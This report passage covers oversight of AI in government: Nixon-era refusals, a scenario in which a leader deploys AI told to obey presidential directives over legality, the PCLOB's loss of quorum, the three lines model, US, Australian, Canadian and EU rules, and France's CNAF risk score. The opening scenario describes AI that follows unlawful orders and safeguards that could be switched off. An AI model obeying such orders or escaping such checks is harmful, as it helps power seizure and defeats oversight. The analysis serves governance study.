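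One of their examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals showed the whole country that something was wrong, and ten months later Nixon resigned.

The same brake exists on a small scale in a benefit agency. Suppose a minister wants Anna's agency to refuse claims from a district that votes for the opposition. If 400 caseworkers handle the claims, the order has to reach all of them, and any one of them could call a newspaper. If language-model agents handle the claims, one official can change one instruction. Where the same officials operate and supervise the system, that official may also review the agents' logs.

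Davidson and colleagues sketch how this could happen to a national government. A popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, give priority to presidential directives and make only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign in protest, but the president goes ahead and the courts allow it. Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to be this obedient by default, since there will be pressure to make them follow the law. But leaders have an interest in obedient systems, and a war or another emergency could weaken scrutiny.

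This is a scenario, and the paper does not estimate how many leaders would try this. The danger, as the paper described it in April 2025, also depends on AI far more capable than the systems of that time. Human officials are not a very reliable safeguard either, since many have carried out unlawful orders. An AI system that refused such orders every time might be a better safeguard, and the paper recommends rules that make AI systems follow the law. But someone has to check that the refusals work and that nobody has switched them off, and the leader they are meant to restrain cannot be trusted to do this.

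The authors therefore want several groups to share authority over powerful AI. They recommend that both the legislature and the executive have enough technical staff to oversee it, and that governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power.

### A privacy board as a model for AI

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effects on privacy and civil liberties. It has five seats, no more than three of which can go to one party, and members serve six-year terms. During the Biden administration, *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposed that Congress either expand the board's mandate to include AI or create a similar body. The White House budget office had just issued rules for AI in federal agencies, but they exempted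 national security systems. People can seldom challenge those systems in court, partly because they may never learn that a system affected them.

The board is an appealing model largely because of its access to information. Its members and staff can see agencies' documents, including classified ones, and question agency employees. If an agency resists, they can take the matter to its head. They can also ask the attorney general to subpoena outsiders, which would matter for AI because private developers hold much of the relevant information. The proposal in Just Security would keep these powers but change much else about the board.

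| | The existing board | The proposed AI body |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Counterterrorism programmes | All AI in national security systems, from the decision to deploy onwards |
| **Members** | Only the chair works full-time | Every member works full-time |
| **Expertise** | Mainly privacy and civil liberties | Also computer science and machine learning, with a committee of outside technical experts |
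| **Access** | Agencies' documents and staff | Also the data, tests and models behind each system, and notice from agencies of new systems |
| **Power over a programme or system** | Recommends changes or an end to it | Recommends changes or an end to it |

Neither body could order an agency to change or stop anything, so neither is a supervisor in the full sense. They would have to rely on publicity and Congress. This sometimes works, and the board's reports on the bulk collection of Americans' call records contributed to the debate about reforming it.

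Critics of such proposals usually object that outsiders lack the access, staff and expertise to supervise a complicated agency. The board mentions no trouble with access in its reports, but its staff was small. In 2023 it had a budget of $12.3 million and 25 employees, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. US counterterrorism spending was about $175 billion in 2018, so the board had roughly seven cents for every $1,000 it was meant to oversee. It had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes since its creation, plus four follow-ups.

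More money would not solve all of this. Just Security points out that judging the risks of an AI tool requires close knowledge of how an agency works, which outsiders find hard to acquire. An outside inspector might read every rule in Anna's agency and still not know that caseworkers confirm forty refusals at a time. The same article describes the board's record as mixed, citing its limited budget and powers and its difficulty keeping enough members.

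### How the board lost its members

The board needs a quorum of three members to act, and vacancies alone have left it short. The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reported that it was down to one part-time member that March and had very few formal powers left.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum through dismissals in January 2025. As JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) recounts, a White House personnel official emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, on 21 January and asked them to resign within two days. They did not, and the administration dismissed them. A third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, also lost her seat. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's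 first term.

LeBlanc and Felten sued. The board's governing law does not expressly forbid the president to dismiss its members, but in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton held that such a power would contradict the board's purpose because it would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). Walton ordered the administration to reinstate them. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended his order on 1 July. In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

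The president won that case on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress may not limit his power to dismiss the trade commission's members. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the commission's executive power to issue binding rules, decide cases and sue in the government's name. The privacy board, by contrast, only investigates, advises and reports. LeBlanc and Felten can therefore argue that *Slaughter* does not cover them, but they must also convince the court that Congress restricted their removal at all.

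Their case was apparently still undecided on 13 November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with them. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that an appeals panel was considering the removal of members of two little-known boards. A ruling on how far *Slaughter* extends to such bodies may therefore come soon.

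The board has continued to work without a quorum. In October 2024, while it still had one, it adopted a policy that lets its staff continue their analysis and publish reports as long as one member remains. Williams has said this puts the board in a stronger position than in earlier periods without a quorum. LeBlanc disagrees. In Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, he pointed out that one member cannot issue reports or guidance for the board, and that her own statements cannot replace an independent review by members of both parties.

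The reports since then give some support to each of them. In April 2026 the staff published a largely favourable review of Section 702, a law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. They warned that the FBI might miss threats if it searched this material for Americans too rarely. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that civil liberties groups dismissed the review as one member's opinion. But another staff report, listed in PCLOB's *Events and Press*, criticised the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats, finding that it lacks rigour and clarity and has little effect on where resources go.

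The quorum rule prevents a single member from speaking for the whole board, which is useful if that member is close to the government. But it also allows a president who does not want oversight to prevent it by dismissing enough members and leaving their seats empty, without having to find loyal replacements.

In the United States after *Slaughter*, an outside supervisor with the power to order an agency to correct an AI system would be more useful to someone like Anna, but courts would be more likely to decide that it exercises executive power. The president could then dismiss its members at will. An advisory body has a better claim to protection from dismissal, but agencies can ignore its advice. Congress could instead give the task to its own audit office, the Government Accountability Office, which is outside the executive branch. *Government Use of AI is Expanding* describes this as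 an advantage but expresses doubt that the office has enough authority to change what agencies do.

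## Dividing supervision between the agency and outside bodies

Many auditors and governments want agencies to supervise their own use of AI and to have an outside supervisor as well. In this layered arrangement, the operator watches the system every day, a separate unit in the agency challenges the operator, and an outside body audits both the operator and the unit.

The outside body then has a narrower task than a sole supervisor, because it mostly checks whether the agency's own checks work. In the US Government Accountability Office's video *Oversight of federal Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems* (2021), Daniel Ho, a law professor, described the office's role as "external oversight, to promote good internal governance". An auditor who had to find every wrong rule at Anna's agency would need to know benefit law, the code and the caseload. It takes much less knowledge to ask who compared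 the income rule with the act, which test claims they ran and what happened to the complaints.

### The three lines model

The best-known layered arrangement is the Three Lines Model, which comes from internal audit. Banks had used it for years before the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, endorsed it in 2013 as the "three lines of defence". The institute revised and renamed it in 2020.

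The first line is the people who deliver the service, and they are responsible for its risks. At Anna's agency these are the caseworkers and the system owner, who log complaints, watch the refusal rate and switch off any rule that goes wrong.

Specialists in risk, quality or compliance form the second line. They help the system owner but challenge the owner's choices. Before launch, the agency's quality unit would run invented claims through the program, including one from somebody with severance pay, and compare the results with the act. The unit has its own manager, so the system owner cannot overrule it, and the agency head settles any disagreement.

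Internal audit is the third line. It checks whether the quality unit ran the tests and whether anyone acted on the complaints, and it retests only a few claims itself. In a company, the internal auditors report to the board, not to the managers whose work they examine.

External auditors and regulators are outside all three lines. Government needs them more than most companies do, because many agencies have no board. The internal auditor at Anna's agency reports to the agency head, who may prefer to keep a costly error quiet. An audit office that reports to parliament avoids this problem.

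The best-known criticism of the model also comes from banking. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that responsibilities had become blurred and that risk and compliance officers had lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in the money. A quality unit in a benefit agency could have the same difficulty challenging a system if the minister has already announced its launch date.

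The model therefore works only if everyone knows who can stop the system. In the FedScoop opinion piece *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, the attorney Arthur Sidney argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when it fails. At Anna's agency, the system owner might be able to suspend a rule for a week, the quality unit to block a launch and the agency head to shut the program down. If the agency has not assigned these powers in advance, all three may know about the fault while the refusals continue.

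Small agencies may be unable to staff three lines for every system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report to a US body that advises on administrative procedure, Karanicolas (2024) looked for ways to organise supervision across agencies. The most comprehensive model he found was FedRAMP, a federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services so that agencies can reuse the results. But he doubted whether one structure could oversee such varied uses of AI. A shared assessment could, for example, establish how often a language model invents facts, but not whether Anna's agency has interpreted its own act correctly.

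### What a second reviewer adds

An additional reviewer helps only by catching faults the others missed. Suppose an agency's systems contain 1,000 faults, and the quality unit and the internal auditor each miss 40% of them. If their misses are independent, the auditor is as likely to catch a fault the unit missed as any other. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the faults, so adding the auditor reduces the number of undetected faults from 400 to 160.

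In practice the misses tend to coincide, because some faults are hard for anyone to see and because reviewers often read the same documents. Correlation measures this on a scale where 0 means that the misses are independent and 1 means that both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of the faults and the correlation is *r*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

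With *p* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.5, this gives 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28, so 280 faults now remain. The auditor is just as skilled as before and the organisation chart looks the same, but the auditor catches only 120 of the 400 faults that the quality unit missed, down from 240.

An independent reviewer can be much worse at finding faults than one who isn't independent and still add as much. If the quality unit misses 40% of the faults and an outside inspector independently misses 70%, both miss 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. This partly answers the objection that outsiders know too little about an agency to supervise it.

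Reviewers may also become less careful when they know that someone else will check. If the unit and the auditor each relax until they miss 60% of faults, and the correlation is still 0.5, together they miss 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 48%. One careful reviewer who misses 40% would do better. All these figures are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain because nobody can count the faults that every reviewer missed.

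One of the main reasons that different checkers miss the same errors is that they all rely on the operator's information. Suppose the approved description of Anna's program wrongly lists severance pay as regular income. The quality unit compares the program with the description and finds that they match. The internal auditor compares a sample of decisions with the same description and finds no errors. An outside body that reads only their two reports will miss the mistake too. To add much, it would have to work from the act itself, write its own test claims or telephone some of the people the agency refused.

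### Four sets of rules

The United States, Australia, Canada and the European Union divide supervision between agencies and outside bodies in different ways. The US rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo by the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Version 2.0 of Australia's federal policy on AI took effect on 15 December 2025, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025).

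The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* dates from 2019, and the table describes the 2023 version. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used for benefits, policing and migration. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses, to December 2027 at the latest. *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Shumaker, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, has since given final approval to amendments with revised deadlines.

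| | United States | Australia | Canada (2023 text) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who operates the system** | The agency, where a named official accepts the risk | The agency, with an "accountable use case owner" for each use | The department, usually under the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | The public authority, as "deployer" |
| **Who checks it** | The agency's chief AI officer, and a reviewer in the agency who did not help develop it | For high-risk uses, a board or senior executive in the agency, with advice from a government committee | The department, and outside experts unless the expected impact is low | Usually the developer before launch; the deployer and a national authority afterwards |
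| **Who can stop it** | The agency | The agency | The department; ministers can refuse to approve the systems with the greatest impact | The deployer or the national authority |
| **Who can grant exemptions** | The chief AI officer | The agency decides whether a use is covered and how risky it is | An act, a regulation or a cabinet order can exclude an institution | The national authority, though police can start first in an emergency |

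Most of these rules would probably not cover Anna's program, because it is rule-based. The US memo expressly excludes such systems, and the preamble to the EU act does much the same. Australian agencies must list the type of AI behind each use, but the four types they can choose from do not include fixed rules, so the new policy may not cover the software that unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments there. Canada's directive and Finland's law do cover rule-based systems. The other three are easier to illustrate if Anna's agency instead uses a learned model to select claims for a fraud check.

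### Officials who promote AI and also police it

Each US agency must have a chief AI officer, who promotes the use of AI and checks whether the agency manages AI's risks. The role began under President Biden, and at least 57 agencies had filled it by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The Trump administration kept both duties but emphasized promotion more. MeriTalk quotes a fact sheet from April 2025 that describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

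An officer who both promotes and supervises an agency's AI projects has a double role like that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power. Combining the roles has some benefit, because an officer who helps to start projects knows which ones exist and has a reason to prevent public failures, which would set back the officer's own cause. But everyone can see the benefit of a launch immediately, while the people whom a fraud model wrongly selects may not complain for years. An officer whose bosses count launches has little reason to look for those people.

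In Australia, accountable officials answer for how their agency carries out the policy on responsible AI use. The government then told agencies to also appoint chief AI officers to speed up adoption. In guidance quoted in iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers* (2025), the finance department warns that acceleration without risk management is "reckless" and that risk management without acceleration leads to stagnation. The department prefers different people for the two posts but lets small agencies combine them.

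Some larger agencies also planned to combine the two roles. iTnews found that the federal police and the securities regulator each intended to give both to one executive. The foreign ministry had a different person in each role, but its chief AI officer reported to its accountable official, who was also the head of IT. This places the official responsible for caution above the one responsible for speed, which may suit a careful supervisor but does not fit the government's guidance that chief AI officers should be willing to "contest default processes and assumptions".

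### What the reviewers can see

In the United States, an agency must test a high-impact AI system and complete an impact assessment before launching it. A system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Systems that decide on benefits or detect benefit fraud are presumed to be high-impact. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, cost and likely effects on people's rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment and notes any gaps. Another official reads these comments and signs to accept the risk.

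The memo does not require this official to follow the comments, and OMB encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the project's success. The reviewer also relies mainly on a document the agency produced, and may never know if it describes the training data wrongly. An agency that cannot see a vendor's model may send the vendor test data and receive the results. The official who accepts the risk then relies on figures from the company that sold the system.

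Canada's directive sorts systems into four levels by how seriously and how permanently they may affect people. From level II upwards, the department must consult at least one qualified outside expert, and at level IV at least two. These experts can come from a university, a research organisation, another public body or a company the department hires. Before using the system, the department must publish their review or a plain-language summary of it. It can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

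Outside experts are less likely to share the department's blind spots, and publication makes their criticism harder to ignore. But the department chooses the reviewers and can pay them, and they cannot veto a launch. The summary may also be much milder than the review. For systems such as the fraud model in Anna's agency, the value of a review depends a lot on whether the reviewers can run their own tests or only read the department's.

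The directive at least gives auditors software to test. If the software is proprietary, the department must obtain every released version and keep the government's right to examine it and to let outsiders audit it. The department must also release source code that the government owns, unless the code handles highly classified data or freedom-of-information law would exempt it from disclosure. An earlier version, published by the Government of Canada in 2021, also let the government's chief information officer exempt code from release. That power had been removed by 2023, though departments can still restrict access to the code they release.

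Australia has planned a further check by other parts of the government. Agencies already have to assess the impact of any use the policy covers and review high-risk uses at least once a year. An AI Review Committee, due to start in mid-2026, would examine every high-risk case by late 2026 or early 2027, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* to the government's AI plan. Its members come from across the public service, and iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* reports that most will be insiders. They have no stake in the system under review, but many will work for agencies whose own AI projects the committee may review next.

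### Stopping a system and excusing it from the rules

A US agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum safeguards. These include monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that the safeguards were in place. But each agency judges its own systems' compliance, and under the memo OMB receives reports but has no express power to shut a system down. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so Anna could not sue merely because her agency had skipped a safeguard. The Government Accountability Office and the agencies' own inspectors general can still investigate.

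There are three ways for a US agency to avoid the safeguards altogether:

- The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".
- The chief AI officer can approve a pilot of "limited scale and duration". The memo sets no maximum for either, but people should be able to opt out where possible.
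- An official can decide that a system which seems to be high-impact is not, because its output is not a principal basis for the decision.

An officer who waives a safeguard must give reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. But nobody outside the agency has to approve the waiver beforehand, and the officer who judges whether a safeguard interferes with operations is also responsible for expanding the use of AI.

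The last exemption could matter most for Anna. Her agency could argue that the fraud model only suggests which claims to examine and that a caseworker makes the decision. Under the memo, a system can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. But somebody would have to test whether the caseworker really decides, and the official who makes the determination works for the agency that wants to use the model.

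In Australia, an agency must notify the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, after deciding to deploy a high-risk use. The notice is "not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case", according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*. The review committee can only give non-binding advice, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Australian Public Service AI Plan 2025* points out, though critical advice could still embarrass an agency.

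Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, Australian agencies also have until 30 April 2027 to identify which of their existing AI uses the policy covers and apply it to them. A model that has been selecting the wrong claimants since 2022 could go unassessed until then.

Canada has the strongest veto of the three countries. The head of the department must approve a level III system, and a level IV system needs the approval of the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. These ministers sit outside the department but belong to the same government, which may have promised the savings the system is meant to bring. The department also completes the questionnaire that determines the level. If it rates a permanent effect as reversible, the system may never reach the ministers. The department must publish the results, so an outsider could at least dispute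 the rating.

Karanicolas warns that assessments of this kind depend heavily on the spirit in which agencies carry them out, and that they handle predictable, easily counted harms better than unexpected ones. He recommends that agencies audit their pilots honestly and plan in advance how to retire a failing system. Such a plan could make managers less likely to keep a failing system because of sunk costs, since a stopping point they agreed on before launch is harder to move later.

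### The EU's outside authorities, and the police

The EU act gives an outside body more power than the other three sets of rules do. A public authority that uses a high-risk system must give trained people the power to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs. If the public authority has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and inform the developer and the national market surveillance authority. The surveillance authority can demand documents, test the system and, if nothing else is enough, see the source code. It can order corrections or prohibit the system, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to it.

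Systems get less outside scrutiny before launch. For most high-risk uses in government, the developer checks whether the system meets the act's requirements, so an agency that builds its own system does this check itself. The agency must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and send the results to the national authority, but it need not wait for approval, so the outside body mainly catches faults after they have begun to affect people.

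The act requires all these national authorities to work independently and impartially. For AI used in policing, migration, border control, courts and elections, the supervisor must also be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions, including freedom from government instructions. Only the general requirement applies to benefit systems, so if Anna's agency used a learned model, its supervisor could be an ordinary regulator without the protection that the court required in *Commission v Germany*.

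Police and migration authorities get some exceptions in return. They register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database. When they develop their own systems, the technical documentation stays on their premises and inspectors must ask for access. In an emergency, the police can start using a system before anyone has assessed it. They must request permission during or after use, and if the national authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

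If a system that identifies people by their faces or other physical traits needs an outside assessment before the police or migration authorities can use it, the supervisor does the assessment. In other fields, a separate certification body would do it. Having the supervisor do it keeps sensitive material among fewer people, but the supervisor must later look for faults in a system it has approved.

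For systems that recognise people from a distance, the act also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Separate checks matter because an officer who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match will probably look less hard for differences. However, EU or national law can drop the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and governments are most likely to use such systems in these fields.

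## What a system's logic consists of and what each disclosure reveals

Readers can check different things about a system from a paragraph on its purpose, from its full source code, and from figures on whom it refuses, as the example of a hypothetical benefit shows.

An act grants a heating allowance to "pensioners" with a monthly income below €1,200. Under the act, a pensioner is anyone who receives a pension, including the survivor's pension that the state pays to widows and widowers. But the programmer listed only retirement and disability pensions, so the program refuses everyone whose only pension is a survivor's pension.

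### From the purpose to the test results

The least an agency can publish is the system's purpose and legal basis. For example, it might state that a program decides claims under section 12 of the Heating Act. A lawyer can then check whether section 12 exists and whether any law allows a computer to decide such claims, but cannot tell how the program applies the section. Many agencies do not publish even this much. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records from registers and inventories covering 72 countries and found that agencies were rarely asked for a system's legal basis, risks, appeal routes or outside evaluations. If a register gives no legal basis for a system, the agency may not have been asked for one.

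A functional specification describes in ordinary language what a program is meant to do. The heating agency's might read, "The program grants the allowance to pensioners whose monthly income is below €1,200." A reader who compares this with the act would notice if the agency had written €1,000 instead. But the specification repeats the act's word "pensioners" without defining it, so it would look correct even if the agency had misinterpreted the word. Even a specification that lists every type of pension shows only what the agency wanted, and the programmers may have built something else.

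Decision rules and thresholds are more exact. They list the conditions in the order the program tests them, with the numbers it uses. Claimants can use them to work out their own results, and a tenants' group could see whether the program counts income before or after tax. The heating agency's rule might be "if pensioner = yes and income < 1,200, grant". This rule also looks correct, because the fault is in how the program decides that "pensioner = yes". Agencies are more reluctant to publish thresholds that trigger inspections, since people could deliberately stay just below them.

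Suppose the agency tests its program on four invented claims. A retired man with €900 a month and a disabled woman with €1,000 should get the allowance, while a retired woman with €1,500 and an employee without a pension should not. The program gets all four right. Readers learn almost nothing if the agency publishes only that its program "passed 100% of tests", but if it publishes the four cases, a widows' association can see that none includes a survivor's pension. Someone still has to notice the omission, and a programmer who forgot widows when writing the rule will probably forget them when writing the tests.

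An outsider who has the purpose, specification, rules and test results may therefore still see no sign of the fault. The Spanish dispute over BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for an electricity discount, was about whether such documents are enough without the code.

### Code, data and versions

The fault is in one line of the source code, `pensioner = pension_type in ["retirement", "disability"]`. Anyone who knows that widows also receive pensions can easily see that this line omits them. A programmer outside the agency could also run the code on any number of invented claims, including ones the agency never considered.

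Published code can still be incomplete. If the line read `pensioner = pension_type in allowed_types` and the list of allowed types was in an unpublished settings file, the code would look correct even if the list was wrong. Readers also cannot tell from the code alone whether the agency runs this version or what officials do with the result.

The program might also refuse widows even if its code is correct. If it looks claimants up in a register that omits survivor's pensions, it will treat every widow as having no pension. A published list of data sources lets an outsider ask what each register contains, but it does not show how many records are wrong. Claimants can usually ask to see their own records, but no outsider can inspect everyone's.

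A version history records each change to the program, when it was made and, preferably, who approved it. Suppose the programmer wrote the faulty line on 1 March 2024 and somebody corrected it two years later. Someone reading the current code would find no fault, and the widows the agency refused during those two years might never learn that they were entitled to the money. The history shows which decisions the agency has to reopen, because it records when the faulty line was added and when it was corrected.

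### A fraud score, published piece by piece

Learned models have parameters as well as code. Suppose the fraud model at Anna's agency uses two factors: whether the claimant has changed address in the past year, and whether the claimant's income is irregular. Each factor counts as 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not. The model first adds up

*z* = −2.0 + 0.9 × (changed address) + 0.7 × (irregular income)

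and then turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The agency flags a claim if the score is at least 0.30.

| Claimant | *z* | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | −2.0 | 0.12 | No |
| Irregular income only | −1.3 | 0.21 | No |
| Changed address only | −1.1 | 0.25 | No |
| Both factors | −0.4 | 0.40 | Yes |

If the agency publishes only the two factors, Anna can check whether it has her address right. She can also object to the choice of factors, for example because poor tenants have to move more often. But she cannot tell how much either factor matters, or even whether it raises or lowers her score.

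With the weights, she can. A change of address, with its weight of 0.9, multiplies the model's estimated odds of fraud by *e*^0.9, or about 2.5. Irregular income multiplies them by about 2. If the agency also publishes the starting value of −2.0, anyone can calculate all four scores, but they cannot tell whom the agency will check without knowing the threshold. The agency would flag everyone who had either factor if the threshold were 0.20, but only those who had moved if it were 0.23.

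With the published threshold of 0.30, the model amounts to a simple rule of checking people who have both factors. Anna lost her job and her income is irregular, so she is flagged only if the agency also believes that she has moved. If the register is wrong about the move, correcting it lowers her score from 0.40 to 0.21 and removes the flag. She could not have worked this out from the factors and weights alone.

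The complete formula still does not show whether the scores are accurate or what the model's builders counted as "fraud" in the past cases they used. Even if the scores are right on average, six in ten flagged claimants have done nothing wrong.

### Refusals and flags by group

Outcome statistics can reveal a fault to people who have never seen the code. For example, the heating agency could publish its refusals by type of pension.

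| Pension | Claims | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| Disability | 10,000 | 1,500 | 15% |
| Survivor's | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| All | 64,000 | 15,500 | 24% |

A journalist would notice the third row immediately. Someone would still have to investigate whether the cause was in the code, the settings or the register, but the journalist would know what to ask. The overall rate of 24% would not have made anyone suspicious. Outcome statistics therefore help only if the agency divides people into the groups that the fault affects, and an agency that has forgotten about survivor's pensions may not think to give them a separate row.

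Statistics can also show unfair effects of a rule that the programmers coded as intended. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, give the example of a program that refuses benefits to people who have been unemployed for more than six consecutive months. The rule does not mention sex, but it may exclude women who have been on maternity leave. Its effect depends on who the claimants are, and the code does not contain that information.

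The same is true of the fraud score. Suppose 1,000 of the agency's 10,000 claimants are seasonal workers, who often move and seldom have a steady income. The model flags 400 of them and 450 of the other 9,000. Inspectors find fraud in 340 of the 850 flagged claims, which is the 40% that the score predicted. But the rate is only 25% for seasonal workers (100 of 400) and 53% for everyone else (240 of 450). The score is accurate on average but much too high for seasonal workers, even though seasonal work is not one of its factors.

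A difference between groups in these figures does not prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in ways that matter under the law. Agencies may not record claimants' ethnicity or disability, which are needed to compare those groups. If inspectors check only flagged claims, nobody knows how much fraud the model misses.

### France's risk score

The French family benefits fund, CNAF, has published nearly all of these layers for a real score. Local offices use the score to choose households for checks, 166,000 of them in 2024. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes a new version of the model, a logistic regression like the one in the invented example. CNAF also put the model's source code online for the first time.

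According to the note, the model predicts which households have received at least €600 too much over at least six months, for whatever reason. Only 7% of the checks triggered by the score end with a finding of fraud, so "fraud score" would be a misleading name. CNAF fitted the model to 12,000 files that inspectors had checked at random, so the training data were not limited to people already under suspicion. Of these files, 18% contained such an overpayment.

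CNAF also lists every factor with its odds ratio, the number by which the factor multiplies the odds of an overpayment. The note covers two sets of factors, one for the months before the state began filling in claimants' income declarations and one for the months after, because the change reduces mistakes. In the first set, having a student child multiplies the odds by 1.5. An average of more than €250 a month from the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low-paid workers, multiplies them by 2.7. Income of at least twice the minimum wage halves them. CNAF gives its reason for each factor and describes what it left out. It excluded sex and address because nothing in benefit law links them to overpayments. It excluded nationality as too sensitive, although the rules differ for foreigners.

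The published model has no threshold score that triggers an inspection. The program scores every household once a month, and inspectors work from a list ranked from highest score to lowest. They also use other information and plan their visits to save travel, so they can skip a household. *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, quotes minutes of CNAF's ethics committee showing that inspectors check almost all files in the top 1%. In practice there is something close to a threshold, but it results from how inspectors work and does not appear in the code.

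Public registers also tend to leave out what officials do with a system. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examined all 409 systems in the Canadian government's AI register and found that the entries describe technical capabilities and efficiency but mostly omit officials' discretion.

La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations are asking France's highest administrative court to end the use of the score. Their case shows why it matters which version of a model is published. When the case began in 2024, CNAF was using a model from 2018, but the code CNAF published in January 2026 belongs to the model that replaced it. The group requested the old model on 28 January and had no answer when it wrote its filing. The note does reveal that CNAF built the old model on data from October 2015 to March 2017 and used it until the end of 2025, through several reforms of the benefits it covered.

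The organisations' main evidence of unequal effects came not from the code but from a study by CNAF's own statisticians, which CNAF had shared with its ethics committee. The study compared the highest-scoring 5% of households with all households. According to La Quadrature du Net, recipients of several benefits, including families who receive an allowance for a disabled child, were over-represented in the top group under both models. Yet the new model contains no factor for disability benefits. These families probably score higher because they receive larger sums in total, which raises the score.

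CNAF's public note mentions an analysis of this kind but gives no figures. It concludes that any differences are justified because the factors serve a legitimate aim and inspectors cannot check everyone. According to La Quadrature du Net, CNAF disputed the study's reliability in court. Ethics committee minutes published by CNAF say the only alternative to factors tied to income would be to select files at random, which would mean giving up the model. The campaigners welcomed the code's publication in a statement on the website of the trade union federation Solidaires but have continued their lawsuit.

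### Five kinds of system

CNAF says it chose logistic regression partly because people can understand it. Many learned models are harder to understand. Rystrøm and colleagues sort the systems that governments use into five types, according to what officials, auditors and citizens can do with each.

| Type | Where its rules come from | What an outsider with access can examine | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
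| **Hand-coded** | People write them | The rules, though there may be thousands | Florida's benefits platform, ACCESS |
| **Glass-box** | Data, in a form that experts can read | The factors and weights | Allegheny County's child welfare score |
| **Black-box** | Data, in a form that even experts cannot read | How the model behaves on test cases | Neural networks for face recognition |
| **General-purpose** | A supplier's training on broad data, plus the agency's instructions | The instructions and the system's behaviour, but seldom the training | New York City's chatbot for businesses |
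| **Agentic** | A general-purpose model that acts over many steps | Also its tools and its actions as it works | Estonia's planned upgrade of its Bürokratt assistant |

The boundary between glass-box and black-box models is gradual, since nobody can understand a regression with thousands of factors. The types describe what people could examine if they had access. Anna can't examine a secret hand-coded program any more than she can a neural network, but the agency could disclose the program's code at any time.

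These distinctions matter because people often apply claims about one type of system to another. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed influential research on AI in government and found that 41% of papers drew broader conclusions than the systems they had studied could support. An agency's claim that "nobody can explain how AI decides" may be true of a language model but not of the program that refused Anna.

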